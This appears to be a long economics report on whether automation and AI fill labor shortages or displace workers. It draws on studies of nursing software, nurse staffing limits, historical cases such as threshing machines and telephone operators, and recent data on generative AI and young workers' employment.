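Newer studies examine hospital mergers. Prager and Schmitt (2021), in *Employer Consolidation and Wages*, found that pay grew more slowly after mergers that greatly increased concentration in the local market, but only for workers whose skills are specific to hospitals or health care. Other mergers had no detectable effect. Four years after a merger that greatly increased concentration, nurses and pharmacy workers earned 6.8 percent less than they otherwise would have, according to NIHCM, a health research foundation. The effect was weaker where unions were strong. Allegretto and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monopsony in Professional Labor Markets*, also found slower wage growth where hospitals consolidated,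 at least in smaller metropolitan areas.

The evidence on hospitals' power over nurses' pay is mixed. Staiger and colleagues note that earlier studies that carefully adjusted for regional differences found no link between the number of hospitals and nurses' pay. During the pandemic, the number of travel-nursing jobs rose far more than their pay did, which means many nurses will travel far for a better-paid job, at least for a few months. Hospitals probably have considerable power over pay in the short run and less over several years. Pay growth was modest in the first half of 2025. *Nurse pay trends signal labor market stabilization*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that medium-sized organizations raised registered nurses' median base pay the most, by 3.2 percent. If hospitals were bidding hard for scarce staff, one would expect larger raises.

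### Order-entry software in nursing homes

Nurses spend a large part of their day on work other than caring for patients. A 2010 audit at Presbyterian Medical Center, an American hospital, found that its nurses spent only two and a half hours of a 12-hour shift at the bedside. New software then saved them 42 minutes of paging colleagues, copying, faxing and tracking down test results. The effect on jobs depends mainly on whether an employer uses such savings to give patients more time with nurses or to employ fewer nurses.

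Lu, Rui and Seidmann studied computerized order entry in 2,119 American nursing homes from 2006 to 2012 (*Does Technology Substitute for Nurses?*, *Management Science*, 2018). In a paper system, a nurse copies out the physician's prescription, often checks it with the physician, and orders the drug from the pharmacy. With order entry, the physician types the prescription, and the system sends it to the pharmacy and updates the resident's record. The share of homes with order entry grew from 9.4 percent in 2005 to 31.8 percent in 2011.

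Nursing homes that plan to hire might also be more likely to buy software, so Lu and colleagues used the share of local hospitals with order entry as an instrumental variable. Homes can share technical services with nearby hospitals, but a hospital's software should not otherwise affect how many nurses a home employs. On average, the software had no effect on staffing. But when the researchers split the homes in half by how far staffing exceeded the legal minimum before the study began, they found opposite effects in the two groups.

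| Change after adopting order entry | Homes with low initial staffing | Homes with high initial staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed nurses | +7.6% | −5.8% |
| Nurse aides | +3.9% | −2.3% |

In a home with 100 residents, that is about 14 more hours of licensed nursing a day at the low end and 11 fewer at the high end.

Lu and colleagues explain the split by how much a home earns from better care. Medicare, which covers short stays after a hospital visit, paid about $500 a day per resident, and Medicaid, which covers most long stays, paid less than $194. Homes compete on quality for the residents who bring in more money. Software raises the quality of care that each hour of nursing produces, which gives homes a reason to buy more hours. But the extra revenue from better care shrinks as quality rises, because a home can at most fill its beds with the most profitable residents.

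In a simplified form of their model, a home employs

s = ln(k × B / w) / k

nurses per resident, where k is how much a nurse gets done, w is the wage, and B measures how much revenue the home stands to lose through poor care. Suppose software raises k from 1 to 1.2. A home where B is 1.6 times the wage employs about 16 percent more nurses. A home where B is five times the wage already has more than three times as many nurses, and it employs about 7 percent fewer. Quality goes up at both.

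The homes' quality ratings rose by 6.9 percent on average, although the margin of error is wide. They also admitted 14.7 percent fewer residents on Medicaid. So the software's benefits to the homes included a more profitable mix of residents, and some poorer people may have had to look for a bed elsewhere.

One reason for caution about the split is that homes starting with unusually many or unusually few nurses tend to drift back toward the average whether or not they buy software. Lu and colleagues found that staffing at both kinds of home was fairly steady just before adoption and changed afterward, which is reassuring, but the two groups were already on somewhat different paths three years before adoption. The study also ends in 2012 and covers software that moves orders around, which does much less than AI that can write a nurse's notes.

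### What AI could save on a ward

Hospitals are now buying AI that drafts notes from recorded conversations, monitors patients through cameras and phones them after they go home. Some also use "virtual" nurses, who handle admission interviews and discharge instructions by video from another building. The argument for these tools is the one a federal advisory council on nursing made for information technology in 2009, that better software could ease the shortage by making nurses more productive. HRSA lists AI among the factors that could make its projections wrong, and mentions round-the-clock monitoring and medication reminders.

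Nurses' unions distrust this argument. In 2014 the magazine *National Nurse* called electronic records a dangerous trend that would "ultimately remove people—face-to-face contact—from healthcare". National Nurses United's *There is No Nurse Shortage* now blames the staffing crisis on hospitals' failure to invest in "safe, quality, human-to-human patient care". On that view, AI that covers for missing nurses lets hospitals avoid the changes that would bring nurses back.

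The best early evidence on AI note-taking comes from physicians. In a randomized trial at UCLA in late 2024, 238 physicians got one of two note-taking programs or none. One program cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5 percent compared with no program. The other made no clear difference. Physicians used the programs in only about 30 percent of visits, and such programs have improved since, so the savings may well be larger now.

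Nurses spend between 15 and 25 percent of their working day on documentation. If AI cut that time by 9.5 percent, it would save a nurse 10 to 17 minutes in a 12-hour shift, or about 2 percent of the working day, well short of the projected 8 percent shortage. If AI cut documentation time by half, it would save between 7.5 and 12.5 percent of the day, about as much work as the missing nurses would have done. Whether AI can fill the gap therefore depends on how much documentation time it saves and on how hospitals use that time.

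With virtual nursing, a nurse still does the work but no longer has to lift patients or stand for 12 hours. This could bring back some of the older licensed nurses who have left the wards, much as sensors may have opened night shifts in Japanese nursing homes to people who would not otherwise work them. A hospital could also use one remote nurse to cover several wards and leave bedside posts empty.

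### How a legal minimum changes the outcome

California was the first state to limit how many patients a hospital nurse may have. It passed the law in 1999, and the limits took effect in 2004. A nurse in intensive care may have at most two patients, and one on a general medical or surgical ward at most five, down from six in the first year. Oregon passed its own limits in 2023. Massachusetts has limits only for intensive care, and its voters rejected a broader law in 2018. Most states have no such limits, and bills for a national limit have repeatedly failed in Congress.

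A hospital with 500 patients and one nurse for every five has 100 nurses on each shift. If software saves each nurse 42 minutes of a 12-hour shift, as at Presbyterian, that frees almost 6 percent of their time. In a state with no legal limit on patients per nurse, the hospital can then cut six nurses per shift and give every patient the same care, with slightly more than five patients per nurse. In a state that sets the limit at five, the hospital has to keep all 100 nurses, and the software improves care by giving each patient about eight more minutes of a nurse's time per shift.

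A limit has this effect only if it is close to what the hospital already does. A hospital with 125 nurses for 500 patients, or one for every four, could drop to 118 nurses without coming near the limit of five patients per nurse. The gap was much wider in American nursing homes. Federal rules from 1987 work out to about 0.3 hours of licensed nursing per resident per day in a home with 100 residents, and the homes that Lu and colleagues studied averaged about 1.9 hours. Some states required more, but the law can hardly have stopped many homes from cutting staff. The homes with few nurses hired more because better care was profitable, and the homes with many cut because they were far above the legal minimum. In 2024 the federal government adopted a much higher minimum of 3.48 hours, including aides. A federal court in Texas struck it down in 2025, and Congress then put off enforcement until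 2034.

A strict limit that stops hospitals from using saved time to cut jobs also stops them from using it to cover a real shortage. Suppose the hospital can find only 94 nurses. With a limit of five patients each, it has to close 30 of its 500 beds, despite the 42 minutes that software saves. Without the limit, the software would let 94 nurses look after all 500 patients as well as 100 did before, and nobody would have lost a job.

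Unions reply that the limit would itself attract nurses, because having fewer patients is one of the things that would bring them back. The hospital in this example would need six more nurses, or about 6 percent. If the short-run estimate by Staiger and colleagues applied, even a large raise would not bring in that many quickly, and the case for better conditions would depend on nurses caring more about their workload than their pay. A statewide limit has an advantage over a raise at a single hospital because it improves the job at every hospital at once, so it can draw people back into nursing instead of moving them from one hospital to another.

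## What happened when past shortages ended

Machines that fill vacancies during a shortage can keep people out of work after it ends, even if they displaced nobody when they arrived. For example, a hospital that was short six nurses and learned to run its wards with 94 nurses and good software has less reason to hire six more when they apply. Earlier shortages give some idea of how often this happens.

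### Machines that are already paid for

In the invented town, a regulation fixed one employer's wage at $35 an hour. The employer had 60 workers and 30 vacancies, and it added 20 machines at a full cost of $40 an hour each. Suppose $30 of that is the purchase price, spread over all the hours the machine will work, and the other $10 is power and upkeep. Economists call the $30 a sunk cost, because the employer has spent it whether or not the machine runs.

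Then workers return, perhaps because they lost other jobs in a recession, and 100 people are willing to work for $35 an hour. Each machine cost $5 an hour more than a worker when the employer bought it, but running one now costs $25 an hour less. The employer therefore keeps all 20 machines and hires until one more worker would add less than $35 an hour, which happens when workers and machines together number 90. It ends up employing 70 people, instead of the 90 it would have employed without the machines. Nobody lost a job to the machines during the shortage, but 20 people are now out of work because of them. Even so, the employer's payroll grows from 60 to 70.

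Selling the machines makes sense only if a buyer pays more than $25 for each hour of work left in them, and there are few buyers when workers are plentiful everywhere. If the employer had rented the machines at $40 an hour, it would return them all and hire 90 people. Much AI software is rented, so sunk purchase prices matter less for software than for robots. However, an employer that has reorganized its work around a program cannot recover the cost of reorganizing.

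The 20 jobs are lost only until the machines wear out. A new machine costs $40 an hour and a worker $35, so the employer hires a person each time a machine wears out. But if the full cost of a machine has fallen by more than an eighth, to below $35 an hour, the employer has no reason to go back to people for any job a machine can do. A temporary shortage therefore has permanent effects mainly if it helps bring the cost of machines below the wage, for example because their makers learn from the first customers.

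Employers also know that shortages end. The first machine is worth $50 an hour while the job would otherwise stay empty, and $35 an hour once the employer could hire a worker instead. Ignoring interest, the machine earns back its cost of $40 an hour only if the shortage lasts at least a third of the machine's working life. If the employer expects the shortage to last half that life, it buys 10 machines instead of 20. An industrial robot lasts about 12 years, so on these numbers a shortage would have to last at least four years to justify buying one.

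### Britain's wars with France

Britain fought France from 1793 to 1815, with one short break. The navy grew from about 16,000 men in 1792 to about 160,000 in 1812, and the army reached about 200,000 in 1813. At their peak, the armed forces took the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of the adult male workforce. By 1821, the army and navy together had only about 124,000 men. The resulting labor shortage is the best historical test of a shortage's lasting effects because it lasted two decades, then ended quickly for reasons unrelated to farm machinery.

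Farmers already had a machine that could replace some of the missing men. Threshing, or beating the grain out of its husks, took about half the labor on English farms from November to March. Andrew Meikle, a Scottish engineer, had invented a threshing machine in 1786, and a horse-driven model let each worker thresh about five times as much as before. But the early machines were expensive and unreliable, and few farmers outside the north of England, where wages were higher, bought one.

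In *Fighting for Growth* (2022), Voth, Caprettini and Trew tested whether the wartime shortage caused such machines to spread. They used army records and the crew lists of 262 warships to trace recruits to about 2,600 equal-sized areas of England and Wales. They then located 4,875 machines using official farm surveys and newspaper advertisements for farms being sold with their equipment. Of these machines, 3,878 did work that people had done by hand, such as threshing or raking hay. The other 997, such as turnip cutters, created work by preparing animal feed that farms had hardly made before.

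Areas that sent more men to war had more labor-saving machines. After accounting for other differences between areas, the economists found little or no such link for the feed machines. If heavy recruitment had simply been a sign of rich or modern farming, one would expect those areas to have more of both kinds.

Machines could still have caused the enlistment by putting laborers out of work. To address this, the economists used the depth of the sea as an instrumental variable. Navy captains had to find their own crews, and at least half of all sailors served against their will. The largest warships needed water about 15 meters deep to anchor, and from there their crews sent small boats ashore to seize men. Among places within 15 kilometers of the coast, those closer to deep water lost more men to the navy but not to the army. Depth did not affect the location of the main commercial ports,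 because merchant ships were smaller.

For example, the Norfolk districts of Smithdon and Clackclose were 32 kilometers apart near the same estuary, with about 1,000 people each and similar shares of them in farming. Smithdon was 2.4 kilometers from deep water and Clackclose was 39. The navy recruited only in Smithdon, which ended up with 14 labor-saving machines to Clackclose's 7. *Where have all the workers gone?*, Caprettini's summary for general readers, reports that along the whole coast, a doubling of recruitment led to about one more machine per area.

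The effect estimated with the instrument is three to five times as large as in the simple comparison. Voth and colleagues blame poor records for much of the gap, since they had crew lists for only about a third of the ships, and only about 30 percent of the entries had a usable place of origin. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect. In *Fighting for Growth*, a newer version of the study, Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2026) write that the evidence "suggests" a causal link, whereas the earlier version claimed to demonstrate one.

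The shortage also raised pay, whereas the end of the Bracero program did not. The difference may be because early threshing machines were too expensive and unreliable to hold wages down. Caprettini quotes an 1800 survey of northern Yorkshire that attributed a 20 to 25 percent rise in wages to the number of men in the navy and army.

Voth and colleagues conclude that the machines stayed in use after the men came home. Their count of machines cannot show this directly, because it combines advertisements from several decades instead of following individual machines from 1810 to 1825. Better evidence comes from the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1841 and 1872. The threshing machines that inventors entered worked faster on average in counties where farmers had adopted more of them, and heavy wartime recruitment also predicts faster machines. In the example,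 a temporary shortage has permanent effects if it leads to machines that cost less than workers at the ordinary wage, and these gains in speed may be how that happened. Places with trained mechanics, such as watchmakers and wheelwrights, also responded more strongly to the loss of men.

In 1832 a government commission asked parishes how threshing machines had affected laborers. Burnham, in Buckinghamshire, answered that wages had not changed at all, but that farmers employed considerably fewer people and had cut back "instantly". A machine did in two months the threshing that had taken the men ten months. Burnham's farmers resemble the employer whose wage is fixed, since they adjusted only by cutting jobs. Laborers also risked losing poor relief if they moved away, because they could claim it only in the parish where they had a legal settlement.

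### The Swing riots

The Swing riots, named after an imaginary leader, Captain Swing, broke out in Kent in August 1830. They spread to 45 counties and became the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of the parishes without a known machine and 26.1 percent of those with one. Winter unemployment was also higher where the machines had spread, at 7.6 percent versus 5.5 percent. Summer unemployment was no higher, which makes sense because threshing was winter work.

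Farmers may have avoided machines where they feared unrest, which would hide part of their effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred not to grow wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, but the two groups were equally peaceful before 1830.

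By this method, one more machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. Much of the gap probably arises because the sources missed most of the machines, which would also explain how the larger figure could be so far above the average of 0.3 riots per parish. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned one in only 36 of them. If the sources recorded only one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and one more real machine led to about 0.7 more riots.

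Machines seem to have caused less unrest where workers could find other jobs. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing center, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the rest. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, on which many laborers had kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive because the soil instrument was too weak to use within these smaller groups.

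Together, the two studies don't fully establish that the war brought in the machines that unemployed men smashed 15 years after Waterloo. The war study explains why farmers near deep water bought machines, and the riot study explains why farmers on light soil did. Many of the light-soil farmers would have bought them without a war. Adoption sped up after 1810 as the machines became cheaper and more reliable, so the shortage may have had little to do with some of the machines that rioters attacked. A bad harvest, Irish immigration and a strained system of poor relief also contributed to the unrest.

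The riot study has only one piece of indirect evidence about what happened when the shortage ended. Parishes with more men per woman in 1801, which had presumably sent fewer men to war, had fewer riots in 1830. Caprettini and Voth take this as a sign that returning soldiers contributed to the riots, but a parish can have more men for other reasons. A direct test would check whether coastal parishes near deep water had more riots than similar parishes farther from it.

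### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Cotton planters in the region depended on Black laborers and on Black sharecroppers, tenants who paid their rent with part of the crop. Local planters effectively ran the Red Cross camps, which took in 45 percent of the Black population in the flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Many camps forced Black refugees to work, and guards beat people who tried to leave. Planters could apply to have their workers sent back, but many families left for Chicago and other northern cities instead of returning.

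*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970 by how much of their land had flooded. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to similar counties that stayed dry, and it was still lower in 1970. By 1930 the flooded counties had only replaced the equipment they had lost. By 1940 they had substantially more than the dry counties, and the gap kept growing. They had an estimated 0.04 more tractors per farm in 1940, 0.17 more in 1954 and 0.62 more in 1970. Counties near other large southern rivers, where this flood did not reach, mechanized no faster than counties farther from a river.

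The planters mechanized permanently, but their workers never returned, so the flood cannot show what happens when a shortage ends, though it does show that the response to scarcity can take decades. It's debatable whether the counties were short of people at all, since their total population hardly changed as more white people moved in. The planters had lost workers they could pay little and had tried to keep through threats of violence and laws against changing employers. Losing them weakened the planters' power over wages. Farmland did not rise in value after the flood, so the planters don't seem to have expected to profit from the change forced on them.

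The mass unemployment of the 1930s may have sped up the mechanization of cotton farming. Tractors reduced the labor needed to grow cotton by about 30 percent, but the harvest still needed many workers, and planters kept tenants all year to make sure they had enough. When the Depression made it easy to hire pickers for a few weeks, a planter could use a tractor for the rest of the year and do without the tenants. Hornbeck and Naidu mention this only as one possible reason for the later mechanization. If this explanation is right, a surplus of workers can help a machine spread when the machine does only part of the job.

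### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, operators, most of them young women, connected American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer by the early 1920s. In 1919 it began replacing operators, one city or exchange at a time, with switches that responded to a dial on the customer's telephone.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, searched AT&T's archives for the reasons it automated. The reasons recorded there include a shortage of qualified operators, rising wages, and the difficulty of connecting calls by hand in large cities. In 1930 one author warned that at the current rate of growth "in a few years we will need most of" the young women in American cities. On that evidence, AT&T would be a clear case of automation that filled a shortage.

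According to the data, scarcity played a much smaller role. Feigenbaum and Gross found no link between automation in a city and the level or trend of its employment rate. The size of the city mattered far more, because the work of connecting callers grew much faster than the number of customers. A network of 45,000 telephones has about a billion possible pairs of callers. The warning about young women was thus a projection of need, like the forecasts for engineers in the 1960s. AT&T had also made the problem worse with its own hiring rules, since it wanted young women of a particular kind and hired no Black operators until after 1940.

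The timing does not fit a response to scarce labor either. The share of AT&T's telephones with a dial rose from 32 percent in 1930 to 60 percent in 1940, when job applicants were plentiful. During the Second World War, when workers were scarce, conversions to dial stopped because the government restricted the use of copper.

The case is better evidence of what happens to workers afterward. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed about 27,000 women from 1920 or 1930, when they were operators, to the next census. Most women changed their names when they married, so the economists used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to trace them. Where they could, they compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhood.

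Operators whose city switched to dialing were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be operators ten years later than those in other cities. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who still worked were about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation than before. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had found work within a year, 18 of them at the telephone company, but many had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

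Women who reached working age after the switch did better. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately, but the share of young white American-born women with jobs did not measurably change. Among those who worked, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points. The occupations they entered typically paid about 1 percent less. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for women who would once have become operators.

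The finding on total employment is less precise than it sounds. The lost operator jobs were equal in number to 0.66 percent of the young women in the group. The estimated change in their employment is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the data cannot quite rule out that it fell by the full 0.66 points. Feigenbaum and Gross also found that the losses tended to outweigh the new jobs in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. Like the English laborers who lived near industrial towns, these women depended on other employers that were hiring.

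### Employers that went back to people

It is hard to find clear cases of an employer giving up a working machine because workers had become plentiful. Caprettini and Voth cite a near example from the agricultural writer James Caird, who described a mid-nineteenth-century Oxfordshire farmer with so many laborers "thrown upon him" that he had the land dug with spades instead of plowed.

Poor relief may explain this. English parishes had to support their poor, and local taxpayers, including farmers, paid for it. Suppose the employer in the invented town had to pay $30 an hour in relief for every person without work. Hiring someone at $35 an hour would cost it only $5 more than leaving that person idle. It would hire all 100 people who want jobs instead of 70, because even the last one would add $20 an hour to its output.

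The Delta and Pine Land Company, one of the largest cotton plantations in the United States, kept its workers for a different reason. It tested tractors in the early 1930s but did not adopt them until the Second World War because, according to Hornbeck and Naidu, a company of its size had to worry about public disapproval of the unemployment that tractors would cause. Unemployment among their workers would have hurt both employers, the farmer through taxes and the company through its reputation, but it does little harm to most employers today.

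### The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022

There is less evidence on the latest shortage than on the wars with France. The worst of the American labor shortage lasted about 17 months, until April 2023, or about 12 percent of the life of an industrial robot. In the example, an employer who knew a shortage would last 17 months would pay at most about $36.80 an hour for a machine, only 5 percent more than for a worker.

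A brief shortage should therefore lead mainly to purchases that were almost worthwhile already. Self-checkout in shops and ordering screens in restaurants may be examples, since both were on sale well before the pandemic. Employers would probably have bought many of these machines a few years later anyway, so the boom may have affected when they bought them more than the eventual number of jobs. But employers did not know how long the shortage would last. A firm that expected to run out of workers altogether, as Amazon's researchers did, had reason to buy much more expensive machines.

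Large projects can also take so long that the shortage ends before they are finished. AT&T needed two or three years to prepare an exchange for dialing. Amazon's Shreveport warehouse opened only after the boom, but the company still planned to copy it, and customers kept booking driverless trucks through the freight slump. In both cases, lower costs were enough to keep the projects going after workers became easier to find.

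Hiring since the boom is a poor measure of the effect of automation. In the study by Raymond and Dillon, monthly hiring fell by a third between early 2022 and late 2024 even at firms that never adopted Copilot. If a restaurant chain installed ordering screens in 2021 and hired a third fewer people in 2024, the cooling labor market alone could explain the whole drop.

A better test would use the method of the naval recruitment study. It would compare two groups of otherwise similar towns, one of which had an especially severe shortage of workers in 2022 for a reason unrelated to machines. It would measure how many people shops, restaurants and factories in each group employ for the same sales once applicants have returned. If the example is right, the difference between the groups should be greatest in the first years and shrink as the machines wear out. Robots that factories bought at the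 height of the boom will need replacing around 2034, and whether people get those jobs back will depend on the price of a new robot then.

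## Generative AI in offices and call centers

Generative AI, which produces text and computer code on request, mainly does office work, whereas industrial robots and driverless trucks do physical work. Employers usually rent it, so they can adopt it without a large investment. If AI mostly does work for which no workers are available, generative AI should spread fastest among employers that struggle to fill office jobs and barely affect hiring where plenty of people apply.

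### Where employers use it

Economists rank occupations by their exposure to AI, roughly the share of their tasks that AI can do or speed up. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a ranking in which software developers, customer service staff, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are highly exposed. The least exposed workers are mostly manual laborers, cleaners and people in hands-on health care jobs. Many of the best-known complaints of labor shortages, such as carriers saying they cannot find drivers, therefore concern work that generative AI can do little of, apart from the paperwork.

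The American vacancy survey doesn't record occupations, so unemployment has to serve as an indirect guide to where workers are scarce. According to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review by Stanford economists, the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points between 2022 and 2026 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Employers could therefore find staff more easily in both groups. Among recent college graduates, many of whom start in exposed office jobs, unemployment reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points from three years earlier.

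Software development is a partial exception. Online job advertisements for developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026, which fits Bezos's prediction better than Huang's. The growth may also be a recovery from the slump in technology hiring that began in 2022.

Employers seem to adopt AI where the work is already digital, whether or not staff are scarce. In the United States, AI use is highest among technology firms and in information-heavy industries such as finance. Ipsos' *Making AI Work for the D9+* (2026), which covers a group of digitally advanced European countries, reports that 88 percent of Swedish information and communication firms use AI. Adoption is lower in wholesale and retail, which employ far more people across the group.

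Most of this use is still limited. In a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms, around 70 percent used AI in 2025 but only 7 percent called their use significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). In American census data, only 5 percent of firms report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses.

### What small firms say about shortages

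At the end of 2024, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in Austria, Britain, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Japan and South Korea. It asked them whether AI helps with labor shortages. According to its report, *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, 31 percent used generative AI.

Among firms that used generative AI and had experienced a skill gap, 39 percent said AI had helped make up for it. This is some of the best evidence that generative AI relieves shortages, because it comes from firms that had a gap to fill. But a firm can have all the staff it wants and still have a skill gap, for example if no one there can analyze data. Among firms that did not use AI, the OECD found that 42 percent thought it could help with skill gaps, while 24 percent thought it could help with a shortage of workers.

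Most firms (83 percent) said generative AI had not changed how many staff they needed, while 9 percent needed fewer and 6 percent needed more. However, 14 percent said they relied less on outside contractors. The firms had already been paying these contractors, so in these cases AI replaced available workers, even if the firms could not have hired their own staff. Companies that Anthropic interviewed also cut contractors first.

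These answers date from 2024, when the models were much weaker. They are pooled across seven countries, so they don't show whether firms in Japan got more relief than firms in Britain or Canada.

The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) reports a newer survey of more than 2,000 small firms in 12 countries, though the sample is not representative. These firms adopt digital tools in general mainly for efficiency and growth. Half of those that did not use generative AI named a lack of skills as a barrier. As with robots in Japanese nursing homes, the employers that struggle most to find workers may be among the last to benefit from it.

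### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew about 6 percent after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

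Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three fifths. If it had grown as fast in the exposed occupations as in the rest, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they started with, instead of 89. That is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

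The shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because young people left those jobs at a higher rate than other jobs. This avoided hiring was large enough to show up in payroll records.

Pay gives no sign that firms hired fewer young people because they could not find them. Among young new hires, starting pay after inflation had no clear relationship with exposure. Flat pay alone does not rule out a shortage, but unemployment among recent graduates was rising at the same time. A shortage is therefore a poor explanation. (The data cover only base pay, and bonuses and shares matter most in some of the exposed occupations.)

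Whether AI caused the shortfall is less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it did. They find that among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth, but the gap shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Part of the gap may therefore come from something else that is hurting educated young people, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

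Timing is another reason for doubt. A Brookings review of this research cites a study in which job advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released and about when interest rates started to rise. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 points came later, and the fall continued after interest rates had peaked, so neither the boom nor the rates easily explain them.

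The best clue that AI plays a part in employment changes is how people use it in each occupation. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand tasks to the model or work through them with it. In occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, young workers' employment did worse, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly work with the model, employment of those over 40 grew slightly faster. Higher interest rates would be unlikely to produce these differences.

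The 19 percent figure probably overstates the national shortfall because ADP's sample contains relatively many large firms and exposed occupations. Some young people may also have found jobs at small firms that the sample misses. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data for about the same period. The two sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

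### Studies that find stable or rising employment

Several other studies find no job losses. Yale's Budget Lab tracks the mix of occupations in the United States and described its first results in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. Makridis and Johnston compared industries, and Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared occupations. Ramp, a spending-management company, studied its own customers, and ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* presents the results as proof that AI adds jobs. A Danish study followed individual workers.

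| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, in Brookings | US workers by occupation, 33 months from November 2022 | The mix of occupations over time, and in the early years of computers and the internet | Share of workers in highly exposed jobs steady, and no rise in exposure among the unemployed |
| Makridis and Johnston | Over 95% of US employers, 2017–2024 | Industries within a state that had more or fewer exposed jobs before the pandemic | Output +10%, jobs +3.9%, total wages +4.8% |
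| Ramp, in ITIF | Ramp's customers, two years after adoption | Heavy users of AI and other firms | Staff +10.2%, entry-level staff +12% |
| Broady and colleagues | US occupations, 2019–2024 | Occupations where AI is more or less applicable | Jobs and pay grew where AI is most applicable |
| Danish study, in SIEPR | Workers linked to their firms | Chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation | No effect on employment, hours or earnings |

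The Yale result is consistent with the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample, and a little over half of those jobs were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. A 19 percent shortfall in those exposed jobs amounts to about 1 percent of all jobs, too little to change the national mix of occupations much. The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one. In June 2026 the Budget Lab again found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

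Makridis and Johnston's figures are the gains associated with being one standard deviation more exposed, a common measure of how far industries differ from the average. Their data include new firms, which studies of existing firms miss. But the gains began in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. Makridis and Johnston credit early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, though few firms could have used them enough to raise a whole industry's output so soon. Their analysis accounts for changes that affected an entire state or industry. But an industry with many programmers in one state could still have gained more from the pandemic's shift to online business than the same industry in another state. The data also end in 2024, and the shortfall among young workers has grown since.

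Total employment in an industry can grow while firms hire fewer beginners. Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, compared industries within states and found that those more exposed to AI hired fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT came out. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that some of these trends may have started earlier.

Even if Makridis and Johnston are right about jobs, workers received only about 29 cents of each additional dollar of output. Wages make up about 60 percent of output in the average industry, so the 4.8 percent rise in total wages equals 2.9 percent of output, while output grew by 10 percent. Makridis and Johnston describe this as a five-point fall in the labor share, but these figures imply a fall of about three points, from 60 to about 57 percent. Total wages are a better test of Andreessen's "premium" than the number of jobs, and workers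 as a group earned more but received a smaller share of output.

Like the early adopters of Copilot, Ramp's heavy users of AI may have been growing faster anyway. Light users had no significant increase in staff. Ramp's customers are also disproportionately technology firms. ITIF estimates that AI created about 119,900 American jobs in 2024 and contributed to only 12,700 layoffs. That comparison leaves out reduced hiring, where the payroll study finds the losses.

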